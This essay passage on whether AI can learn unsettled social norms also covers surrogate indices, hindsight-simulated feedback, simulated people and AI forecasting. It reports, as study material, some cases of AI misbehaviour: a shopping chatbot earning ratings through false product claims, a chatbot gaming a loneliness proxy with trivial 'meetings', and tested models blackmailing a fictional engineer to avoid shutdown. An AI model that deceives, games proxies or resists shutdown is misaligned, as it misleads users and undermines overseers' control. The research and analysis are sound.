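Giving people the power to stop a system may also help. In Eiser and White's chart of Slovic's nuclear data, news that a local board could close the plant raised trust the most, and ranked well above news of five years without problems.

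## Can an AI learn norms that people have not settled yet?

An AI system can learn what people are arguing about and forecast how the argument will end, but it can't learn the norm they will settle on, because that norm doesn't exist yet. For example, parents, teachers and officials are still working out whether a ten-year-old may use a chatbot for schoolwork. They are doing this through complaints, votes and trial runs, and more than one outcome is possible.

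Predicting how people will settle a norm is different from helping to settle it. A journalist who has watched a whole trial may correctly predict an acquittal, but the defendant goes free only when the jury acquits him. A juror can both predict the verdict and help decide it, and if she shares her prediction, she may change the verdict.

### Two school districts that changed course twice

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, both restricted AI, softened their position and then restricted it again in less than four years. The early dates in this table come from *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

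| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks (January) | Bans ChatGPT (December) |
| Later in 2023 | Chancellor is ready to "embrace" its potential (May) | Superintendent considers a more permissive policy (August) |
| March 2024 | | Launches its own AI platform, which later fails |
| March 2026 | Issues its first AI guidelines, which restrict nothing | |
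| September 2026 | Pauses student use up to eighth grade for a year | Blocks generative AI for all students |

Someone extrapolating from January 2023 would have wrongly expected lasting bans, and by that August would have wrongly expected the rules to keep loosening.

The districts also reached similar rules in different ways. In New York, parents organised against the March guidelines and pressed for a moratorium, according to *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026). In Los Angeles, the ban surprised parents and even the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

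Neither district has settled the question. New York's pause covers nearly 600,000 children, but up to 50,000 high school students may try five approved tools. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. A coalition that includes students, parents and teachers will study the results and recommend rules for later years, according to the city's announcement, which Hetzscholdt (2026) republished in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*. Los Angeles is reviewing its policies while its ban runs through the 2026–27 school year, as Merod reported in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026). A model could memorise every rule schools have this year without learning what parents will find acceptable in 2030.

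### How reactions turn into a norm

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, offer an account of how a norm comes into being. In their theory, people mostly don't calculate which action would bring the best results. They act on a sense of what someone like them does in a situation like this, much as a language model continues a text. Applied to schoolwork, the process might go like this:

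1. A father hears that his daughter's classmate wrote an essay with a chatbot. He has no precedent for this, so he draws on similar cases, such as copying from a friend or hiring a tutor.
2. He grumbles about it to another parent. The classmate never hears him, but the other parent now has an example of someone disapproving.
3. She is a little more likely to disapprove next time, which gives other people another example.
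4. Eventually many people disapprove largely because others have done so before.

A norm exists at the fourth step because the sanctions themselves have become a widely shared convention, as Leibo and colleagues' definition requires. Before that, a model can find individual reactions but no shared standard. If the first few parents had not minded, the town might have ended up with a different norm.

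Official rules can also start this process. Researchers compared American states that legalised gay marriage at different times and found evidence suggesting that legalisation itself changed people's attitudes. New York's moratorium might similarly make parents more suspicious of chatbots, even though parents' suspicion helped bring it about.

The theory also implies that a fixed list of rules can't keep up with changing norms. Officials can rewrite an explicit rule quickly, but unspoken norms change only through repetition. The 2024 version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, adds that a single standard for every situation and community would probably please nobody. It proposes many AI systems that communities can adapt to their own standards. On this view, people in a society don't need to share the same values, because they have courts,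 customs and other ways of living with disagreement.

I find the account of how norms form persuasive, but it is still mostly a theory. Leibo and colleagues only conjecture that groups will keep their established norms and that newcomers will adopt them. The account also explains what people accept better than it explains what they should accept. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that people once considered slavery appropriate. A system that tracked every norm perfectly could still lack value competence, because people's interests may require something that the norms around them don't.

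### What a constitution leaves open

Gillian Hadfield reaches a similar conclusion from the history of law. In *Alignment is social* (2025), a talk to AI safety researchers, she criticises two common ways of teaching models about values: collecting people's preferences, as RLHF does, and training a model on written principles, as constitutional AI does. Both treat norms as already stored in people's heads or on paper. Hadfield thinks norms keep changing and are produced by what she calls institutions, which include courts but also ordinary conversations about whether a colleague should have left the milk out.

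Her best example is the phrase "due process". A constitution can promise due process without defining what it requires in a particular case. Courts work that out, using further rules about who may argue, what evidence counts and how nine judges resolve a disagreement. Similarly, a document can instruct a chatbot to care about its users' wellbeing without specifying whether it may say "I love you" to a lonely man.

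A member of the audience objected that each person must carry a model of these institutions in their head, which RLHF could extract. Hadfield agreed but said the institutions keep changing, and gave the example of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained on last year's judgments therefore still needs data on what people do now.

A constitution can still be useful because a developer can revise it and include guidance on how the model should behave while a question is unsettled, such as avoiding steps that would be hard to undo. It may not be able to do more than that before people have decided.

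Hadfield also distinguishes aligning with institutions from taking part in them. An AI system could follow the verdicts of a citizen jury without serving on it. Such juries could judge new cases within days. But a jury's verdict on a declaration of love would still come from only a few people, and the public might react differently.

### Cruelty to a chatbot

Companies also propose norms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. The ban applies only to extreme cases with no discernible purpose, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research remain acceptable, as Goa noted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026). Claude can end the conversation as a sanction.

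The announcement drew a backlash. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a debate over empathy, users' control and whether to treat software like a person. Goa reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and Pope Leo XIV both deny that an AI system could be conscious. If they are right, the ban can't spare Claude any suffering.

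By Leibo and colleagues' definition, Anthropic's ban on tormenting Claude is a rule but not yet a norm, because one company's enforcement isn't a widely shared pattern of disapproval. A norm would be forming if people began to wince when a friend showed them how he torments a chatbot. If they laughed instead, the ban might remain only a rule in the terms of service. It is hard to predict how people will react, partly because their reactions may depend on whether they come to believe that AI systems can suffer. Users can ask Claude about that, so its answers could influence whether they accept the rule.

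### What people expect of an AI friend

People have fairly detailed expectations of human relationships. Americans expect siblings to look after each other without keeping track of who owes what, and expect more hierarchy and less care between a boss and an employee. These expectations help predict what people condemn. For example, refusing a reasonable order seems worse at work, while ignoring someone's distress seems worse between friends.

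People's expectations are much less clear when an AI system acts as a tutor, therapist or friend. Friends are supposed to help each other, but a chatbot has no widely recognised needs, and the company behind it may profit from the friendship. A student might accept correction from an AI tutor but resent it from an AI friend, even if the same model produced both replies.

Psychologists have proposed surveying people about how much care, hierarchy and exchange they expect in each role, then testing whether the answers predict their judgments of particular acts. These surveys could start without years of waiting. But the answers would reflect first intuitions, which may change as people get used to AI systems. They may also be poor predictors of how people react, since some people treat an AI system as if it had desires while denying that it has any.

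The evening chatbot is a particularly awkward case. Leibo and colleagues' theory mainly concerns behaviour between strangers, whereas what is appropriate among friends depends more on their shared history. The chatbot may have months of history with the lonely man, yet one company decides how it behaves towards him and a million others.

### How fast a norm can tip

If norms form in predictable ways, an AI system might not need to wait for people to settle a norm before learning it. The best-known evidence for this predictability is a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. People in online groups met in pairs and tried to give the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had agreed on a name, a committed minority kept using a different one. According to Leibo and colleagues, the whole group adopted the minority's name once the minority passed about 25% of the group.

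A threshold like this makes change fast but hard to forecast. In a group of 24 people, 25% is six, so one person could decide whether the old name survives. Suppose the same threshold applied to parents who oppose chatbots in school, and a survey of 100 parents found 25 firmly opposed. The margin of error would be about 8.5 percentage points, so the true share could be well below or above the threshold. Narrowing the margin to one point would require surveying about 7,200 parents.

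The real-world threshold may also be different, because nobody in the experiment had much reason to care which name won, while parents care a great deal about their children's schooling. Leibo and colleagues mention research suggesting that people often need encouragement from several sources before they adopt a new norm. Language models' weak record on past changes in everyday norms is another reason for doubt. Knowing that norms can tip suddenly helps a forecaster decide what to measure, but not predict when the change will come.

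Groups of language models can form conventions too. In 2025 Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had models play a similar naming game. The models settled on shared names without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn those names. AI systems can play thousands of such rounds in the time a parents' association takes to arrange a meeting. That could help the systems coordinate with each other, but it wouldn't oblige parents to accept the resulting conventions.

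### Matching behaviour without a norm

Even when everyone behaves the same way, there may be no norm behind it. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) showed why this matters in *Behavior is Not Enough*, using a simulation of 12 language-model agents in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to give to its group. The program multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally.

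An agent therefore got back only 0.4 points for each point it gave. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 16 points. If one kept its 10 points while the other three gave everything, it finished with 22 and they each finished with 12. If everyone in a group gives a lot, the group could have a norm of generosity, but its members could also be copying each other or hoping for better treatment later.

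To help tell these apart, the researchers privately asked each agent what it considered typical and what it considered socially acceptable. Agreement among the agents grew on both questions but remained weaker on what was acceptable. An agent that gave one point less than it considered acceptable tended to give about 0.21 points more in the next round. For GPT-4o-mini, however, this effect was close to zero, although it did adjust towards what it considered typical.

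These were small, old models, and their reports may not be beliefs in the human sense. The questions also changed the game, because each agent saw its earlier answers when making later choices. Adding the questions raised average giving by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model.

In Los Angeles, for example, software now blocks generative AI on students' school laptops and tablets. An observer might see a whole class working without it, but that wouldn't show that the students disapprove of chatbots or avoid them at home. An AI system would learn more about their norms from how they react when a classmate admits to using one.

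### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, it is so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI has already become harder for schools to block. In 2022, a district could block a chatbot by blocking one website, but it had almost no evidence about how chatbots affected learning. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that by September 2026, AI was so widespread in ordinary software that switching it off for a whole district was very difficult and perhaps impossible. New York has dropped more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features switched off.

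Because of this dilemma, schools that wait for norms to settle take a risk whether they ban chatbots or allow them. If they ban chatbots until everyone agrees, people may never get the experience they need to form a sensible view. If they allow chatbots everywhere, habits and contracts may settle the question before there is enough evidence. A norm could then be stable mainly because changing it had become too difficult.

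Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can reverse. New York's pause fits that advice fairly well, since it expires after a year and comes with small pilots. Google also plans to give schools an on/off switch for AI, as Jiang reported in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (2026). Schools would still have to decide how to use the switch, but it should make a mistake easier to correct.

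### Can AI speed up the arguing?

AI systems could help people reach agreement sooner. They can translate a parent's objection, summarise thousands of comments and point out where opponents already agree. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues described a system that drafted statements of a group's shared view and revised them in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

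How much time this saves depends on what people are waiting for. Suppose New York's coalition needs 40 weeks, about a school year, to run its pilots and eight weeks to hear from the public. If AI cut the hearings to one week but the pilots took just as long, the total would fall from 48 weeks to 41, about 15%. The saving could be much larger for a question that needs no new experience, such as how to word a rule that most people already support.

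Faster agreement may also be less durable. People sometimes change their minds because a neighbour's child had a bad year, and a quick consultation would end before that happened. Another reason for care, from the 2024 theory of appropriateness, is that every decision about a shared AI system creates winners and losers, and a society has to keep the losers engaged. A mother who argued against chatbots and lost may accept the result because she had a fair hearing, but she has less reason to accept it if a model only predicted, correctly, that she would lose.

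An AI's correct prediction of a norm doesn't have the same authority as people's agreement to it. The difference matters more when a rule burdens people who object to it than for arbitrary conventions, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, where people mainly need to choose the same side.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

However, a prediction can gain authority without anyone deciding that it should. Hadfield's simulations include sources of guidance, called altars, that are authoritative only because every agent knows that the others also look to them. If most parents asked the same chatbot what other parents would accept, its forecast could become authoritative in the same way.

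Suppose a school has 100 families. Twenty will allow chatbots for homework whatever anyone else does, and 20 will never allow them. The other 60 will allow them if they expect at least half of the families to.

If a trusted chatbot predicts that 80 families will allow it, the 60 go along. If the chatbot predicts that only 20 will, the 60 refuse. Either prediction comes true, so training a model to be more accurate would not favor either one. Whoever decides which prediction the parents see would in effect be choosing the norm.

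A developer could reduce this influence by having the chatbot describe both possible outcomes and explain that 60 families are waiting to see what the others do. Those families might then talk to each other about what they want.

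## How far can proxies, simulation and forecasts shorten the wait?

Early measurements, simulations and forecasts can sometimes eliminate most of the wait. In a California job-training programme, a year and a half of records was enough to estimate an effect that took nine years to observe. But somebody has to wait the full time at least once to find out whether such a shortcut works, and a new kind of AI system may be too different for the earlier check to apply.

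### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Suppose a developer wants to know within a month how an evening chatbot will affect men's loneliness after five years. It could measure proxy outcomes, such as how often the men see their friends. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several proxy outcomes into one prediction.

Their method needs two sets of data. The old data cover people whose early measurements and late outcomes are both known. The new trial shows who received the product and what their early measurements were, but its late outcomes haven't happened yet. The calculation has three steps:

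1. In the old data, find the average late outcome *Y* among people with the same early measurements *S* and the same background *X*, such as age. This average is the *surrogate index*, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].
2. Use each person's early measurements in the new trial to calculate their index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

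Here is an invented example. Suppose the old data give this relation:

loneliness after five years = 2 + 0.3 × weekly hours with a chatbot − 0.5 × weekly meetings with friends

In the new trial, the chatbot adds 2 hours a week and removes 0.4 meetings. The predicted effect is 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8 points more loneliness. The formula's constant, 2, cancels out because it applies to both groups.

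The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness* means that the two groups in the new trial differ only by chance, apart from any background differences that the researchers adjust for. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy* means that the early measurements capture everything the product does to the late outcome. Among people with the same measurements and background, knowing who had the chatbot would then tell you nothing more about their loneliness in year five.
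- *Comparability* means that people with the same measurements and background have the same range of late outcomes in the old data and in the new trial.

The table shows what happens to the example when surrogacy or comparability fails. The predicted effect is +0.8 in every row.

| What is true of the chatbot | True effect on loneliness |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | +0.8 |
| It also makes men less patient with their friends, which nobody measured and which adds 0.5 | +1.3 |
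| Lonely men choose to use chatbots more, so an hour really adds only 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Unlike older chatbots, it encourages men to go out, so an hour removes 0.1 | 0 |

A larger trial wouldn't fix any of these errors. With a million users, the developer would get a very precise estimate of 0.8 even if the true value was 1.3. The early and late effects of a change can even be opposite, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could raise short-term engagement but reduce the number of users who stay.

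### Six quarters instead of 36

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial that began in the late 1980s, 4,405 people in Riverside took part in GAIN and 1,040 formed a control group. Over the next nine years, GAIN raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers then pretended not to know this result. They used nine years of records on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted average employment over the whole period. They applied that relationship to the early records from Riverside.

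| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far | Predicted effect over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the prediction was only 0.3 points too low. The benefit faded, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have predicted 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure.

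This is an impressive result, but the index didn't have to predict the full nine years. The outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, including six that the researchers had already seen. Those six account for about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36).

Choosing six quarters is also easier in hindsight. A researcher who stopped after two would have predicted about half the true effect and could not have detected the mistake from the Riverside data available at that point. The old data took as long to collect as the result they replaced, so the method would have saved no time for the first programme of this kind, though it does for later ones.

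Athey and colleagues had the full records, so they could also test the assumptions. After six quarters, surrogacy looked reasonable. Comparability failed the test, because people in Riverside had somewhat different long-term employment from people elsewhere with similar early records. The difference was only about one percentage point and had little effect on the result here.

But the prediction depended heavily on both assumptions. Without comparability, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points. Without surrogacy, the range was −18.6 to +12.4. The early data alone couldn't show whether the programme helped or harmed people in the long run.

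Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies. A later job-training programme could use the index that worked for GAIN. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides a possible business entry. Its index, based on more than a month of data, gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. No index has yet been shown to match the long-term results of talking with a machine every night for five years.

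### What online companies have found

Online companies have probably compared more early and late results than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. An early measurement of the outcome itself often predicted the later result as well as a more elaborate index did.

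The exceptions matter more for the evening chatbot, because in them people responded well at first to something that served them worse. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, which mainly exposed them to more clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications in another test, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

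Companies also mostly measure whether customers stay and spend money. If the lonely man still talks to his chatbot every night in year five, a company could count him as a success, whatever has happened to his friendships. The Netflix result is therefore good evidence that early behaviour predicts later behaviour over a couple of months, but much weaker evidence that it predicts wellbeing over years.

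Sigerson and colleagues also found that the experts widely agreed an index works well only for experiments like those it was built from. An index built from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking system. The experts were especially wary of relying on simple early readings for new products or radical changes to existing ones.

A proxy can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once it is used as a target. One participant gave the example of a company that finds its users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company starts sending everyone a notification on day seven, more people will open the app that day, but they may have no more reason to stay.

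Training an AI system on an index could cause the same problem much faster, because trial and error reinforces any behavior that raises the score. Suppose a developer rewards its chatbot for lowering predicted loneliness in the invented formula, where each extra weekly meeting with a friend lowers the prediction by 0.5. If a two-minute chat at the bus stop counts as a meeting, the chatbot could earn the full reward by arranging these chats instead of dinners.

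### Showing raters a simulated future

*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues introduced in January 2025, changes what raters know when they judge an answer. In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. The shopping chatbot could therefore earn good ratings for false claims about televisions.

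RLHS delays the rating until after a simulated outcome:

1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted.
3. The rater sees this outcome and then rates the chatbot.
4. Training then uses the ratings as in ordinary RLHF.

The simulator calculates the consequences of the purchase without using the chatbot's description of the product. It may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making the television sound better.

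Liang and colleagues trained language models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using a larger language model to play the customers and raters. In all three settings, training on immediate ratings made the advice less useful, while training with hindsight made it more useful.

They then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of the shopping chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

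| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after any outcome was revealed (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so ordinary ratings would have given the developer almost no reason to prefer the honest one.

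This is good evidence that simulating the future can remove a reward for deception, but much weaker evidence about slow outcomes, because the participants shopped for imaginary needs and learned the result within minutes.

For the evening chatbot, the simulator would have to accurately predict how five years of nightly conversations affect a man's friendships. If it wrongly predicted no harm, raters would see a good outcome and training would encourage more such conversations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes that unfold in many stages over a long period will need more elaborate simulation. Even then, someone would have to check the predictions against years of real outcomes.

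### Simulated people

Language models can already predict some human reactions well. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with more than 100,000 real participants in total. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85 across 476 effects. It was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the accuracy wasn't just due to memorization.

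In a typical experiment of this kind, someone reads a short message and answers questions a few minutes later. GPT-4 was good at predicting which messages would work better, but tended to overestimate their effects. Its predictions were also less accurate for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life.

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou found a related weakness when they had GPT-4 repeat 154 experiments from psychology and management. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but it also produced a significant effect about 72% of the time when the original researchers had found none. A developer who used it to screen a chatbot for harm could get many false alarms.

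Specialised training can help language models predict people's choices. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they trained on more than ten million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, including in some tasks that differed from those in its training.

Predicting how a particular person will react is harder. A *digital twin* is a model's imitation of a real person, based on what they have said about themselves. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The twins predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. So if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, their twin gets 68% right.

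Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported weaker results in 2025. They built twins from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, people's answers and their twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The detailed personal data helped somewhat to tell people apart, but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of the group's average.

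The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many survey questions ask about stable opinions that a two-hour interview is likely to reveal, while the new studies put people in situations they hadn't discussed. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Similarly, Eriksson and colleagues found in 2026 that language models underestimated how much everyday norms differ between societies.

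A twin of the lonely man might therefore predict what he would say about chatbots today, but it would have much more trouble predicting whether he will be one of the few men who stop seeing their friends altogether. A simulation that makes people too similar is especially likely to miss harms that affect only a few people.

### AI forecasters

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the near future, such as who will win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) attributes this mainly to specialised systems that combine language models with research tools. Alexander expects general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to catch up by the end of the year.

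ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

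The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts.

Live contests avoid that problem, and the gap in them between professional and AI forecasters has become very small. In mid-2025, a team of professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the gap had fallen to 0.26 points and was not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual AI system.

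Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges them close to human performance, although he now works with an AI forecasting company.

A developer, however, needs to forecast whether the chatbot will make men lonelier. A correct forecast that nightly users will be lonelier than other men in 2031 wouldn't show that the chatbot made them lonelier, because lonely men may be more likely to start using it.

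Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (what will happen *if* something else does) when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute's researchers are now testing predictions about causes in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Success in the game would be only indirect evidence about the lonely man, because researchers can't rerun his life in the same way.

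### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple tools. They think people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly a matter of chance. A computer can gain a great advantage in chess by searching through more moves, but they argue that simple tools and well-trained teams can already extract almost everything useful from the data available for forecasting.

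Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where people gained little from forecasting as accurately as possible, so he sees no reason to think that people have reached the maximum accuracy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misses their point, because they count training and tools as part of human ability. They also say that the limit isn't fixed, since better data, such as better polls, can reduce the remaining error.

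Current results don't settle the argument. AI systems that have just caught up with top forecasters could be about to level off, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or to pull ahead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander admitted that he had found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. He expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

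This disagreement matters less for slow feedback than it might seem. If Alexander is right, a better reasoner may learn more from a month of data about the chatbot. But if the early data are the same whether the chatbot is harmless or harmful in year five, no forecaster can use them to tell which it will be, so both sides can agree that a five-year trial would help.

### Forecasts that run for years

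Nearly all the evidence of AI forecasting skill comes from questions that are settled quickly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 AI systems competed in spring 2026 on 297 questions, all due to be decided by the end of May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench also lean towards the shortest forecast periods. Five-year forecasts made today can't be scored before the end of 2031.

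Alexander tried a longer-range question himself, asking two AI forecasters how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7% and the other at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. One of the AI forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a human team might have needed weeks. The three forecasts are similar, but they could all be based on the same evidence and share the same mistake, and nobody can check them against the outcome for another 14 years.

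Human forecasters have a somewhat longer record. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted events related to risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. This suggests expert knowledge gave little advantage over about three years, but it doesn't show that either group predicted well.

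AI itself has been unusually hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated 18 months of progress, though the experts were closer. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous open question in mathematics, that year.

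Some people did better by extending trends in computing power and model performance. The best-known case is Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which was accurate about technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) notes that Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and teams of AI agents. Nardo argues that the methods behind such successes often don't work or give the wrong answer in politics and culture.

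That makes it hard to predict the evening chatbot's effects from its technical progress. A graph of model performance might show how persuasive the chatbot will be in 2031, but not whether the man's friends will still invite him to dinner.

### When older outcomes are enough

All these shortcuts need checking against outcomes that took the full time to appear. Checking an index requires old data in which people's late outcomes are known, and checking a simulator requires real lives to compare with the simulated ones. Forecasters have to be tested on questions that stayed open for years and now have answers. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that for checking an index there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

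Even a few long experiments can help a lot, but learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has proxy outcomes. The invented loneliness formula has two proxy outcomes, so it would need at least two five-year trials. These could run at the same time, so the wait would still be five years.

More trials would make the check more convincing. If an index predicted the right direction in 20 long trials out of 20, it could still be wrong up to 14% of the time, by the same reasoning as for a clean safety record. That figure would apply only to similar products. Because companies tend to stop experiments when early results look bad, their archives may contain few examples of the slow harms that a developer most needs to recognise.

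Data on past outcomes can be enough when an AI system changes how often something familiar happens. For example, researchers could study how seeing friends less affects loneliness by looking at people who moved to a new town or retired, many of them long before chatbots existed. A chatbot's developer would then have to wait only long enough to see how much less its users meet their friends.

In the invented example, the lost meetings account for 0.2 of the predicted 0.8 points. The other 0.6 come from the hours with the chatbot, and nobody could have measured their effect before such chatbots existed. So older outcomes could replace the wait for a quarter of the prediction. For the shopping chatbot, they could replace nearly all of the wait, because people have long known what it is like to own a television without the feature they wanted.

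Developers can also test a forecaster on questions whose answers are already known. They could train a model only on text from before 2015, ask it about social changes by 2020, and compare its answers with what happened. Excluding later text would probably require training a new model, which is expensive, but the test would measure skill at five-year forecasts within weeks. However, it would test the model on a world without ChatGPT, and a model that predicted that world well might still be wrong about this one.

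The developer can partly check the index before the five years are over. Suppose the index predicts that the chatbot will add 0.3 points of loneliness after one year, and the trial finds 0.6. The developer then knows four years early that the index is missing something. If the trial finds 0.3, the index has passed one test, but an effect that begins in year three could still prove it wrong.

How accurate a shortcut has to be depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to add a reminder to call a friend may only need to know that isolation is more likely to get worse than better, and it can remove the reminder later if it doesn't help. A developer that wants to promise that five years of nightly use is safe would also need to know the size of the effect, including for the few men who react worst.

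## Does competence with values come before or after other capabilities?

Language models learned to recognise good conduct early, but they still don't reliably behave well. By 2025 they could predict everyday American norms better than nearly any individual. Yet in tests that year, models from across the industry sometimes took actions such as blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

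Even before those tests, researchers were arguing about whether AI systems will become good at values before or after they become powerful. Part of the disagreement is about whether being good at values means knowing what people want or acting on it.

### Why values might come first

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that values are the easier thing to learn. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

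1. People write constantly about what they value, so a model that learns to predict text picks up human values almost for free.
2. Judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it.
3. Developers' experience fits this. In RLHF, the part that scores a model's answers is often just a small addition to a large language model.
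4. A system that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can play safe by assuming it is bad. Learning to do something new is harder, because the system has to explore.
5. As a system grows, its judgment should therefore extend to new situations at least as far as its ability to act in them.

The weak point is that a judge needs to see the outcome. A judge can assess a proof from the page alone, but can't see the effects of five years of evening conversations in the transcript of the first one. The people who tested Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots liked the dishonest one as much as the honest one until they found out what they had bought.

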